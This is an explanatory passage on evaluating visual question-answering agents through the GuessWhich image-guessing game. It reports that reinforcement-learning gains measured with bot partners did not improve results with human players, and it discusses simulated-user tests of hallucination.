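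An agent that answers from habit, without using the photo, can't help much in this game, because it would give the same answers whichever photo was secret. If the pool has 16 photos and each question divides the remaining ones in half, four accurate yes/no answers are enough to find the secret one. However many questions a blind agent answers, it won't rule out any photos that the caption hasn't already ruled out. The person doesn't need to compare ALICE's wording with a reference, so a plain "yes" can be as useful as a full sentence.

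Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared two versions of ALICE. One had learned to imitate the human answers in VisDial. The other was trained further with reinforcement learning, playing a similar game with a questioner bot and receiving rewards when the bot's estimate of the photo improved. Earlier research had found that this training made pairs of bots much better at picking the secret photo.

People played 560 games, half with each version. The table gives the average number of guesses needed, including the last, correct one.

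| Questioner | ALICE trained by imitation | ALICE with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Bot trained by imitation | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Bot with reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The extra training didn't help people. They needed slightly more guesses with the retrained ALICE, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). They also rated the two versions about equally for accuracy, fluency and understanding of the image. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that a bot's improvement with another bot doesn't seem to predict improvement with people.

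The rest of the table suggests that most of the improvement came from retraining the questioner, which then repeated itself less and asked questions more closely tied to the image. Changing ALICE also made little difference when either bot asked the questions, and the improvement disappeared when a person asked them instead. A team's score can therefore rise without the answering agent getting any better at interpreting the image. Comparing every combination of partners shows which one has improved.

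The game has other limitations. Human teams needed about 25% fewer guesses than random guessing would, but some of this advantage may have come from the caption. Comparing them with players who saw only the caption, or who talked to a blind agent, would isolate how much ALICE's answers helped. Results also depend on how well people ask questions and on how similar the photos in the pool are. A single wrong answer sometimes misled a player for the rest of a game.

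Li and colleagues recently tested models with simulated users, which are cheaper than human players and adapt their questions to the model's earlier replies. The rate of hallucination per turn was highest when questions assumed something false. Follow-up questions also caused models to change colours and other details they had previously described correctly.

But Li and colleagues score the replies for hallucinations and coverage of the scene, and don't measure whether the user reaches the goal. If a visually impaired user is looking for a restroom whose sign is clearly visible in the photo, the reply "I can't tell" contains no hallucinated object, but it doesn't help the user find the restroom. In GuessWhich, the person would need more guesses if the agent kept giving this reply.
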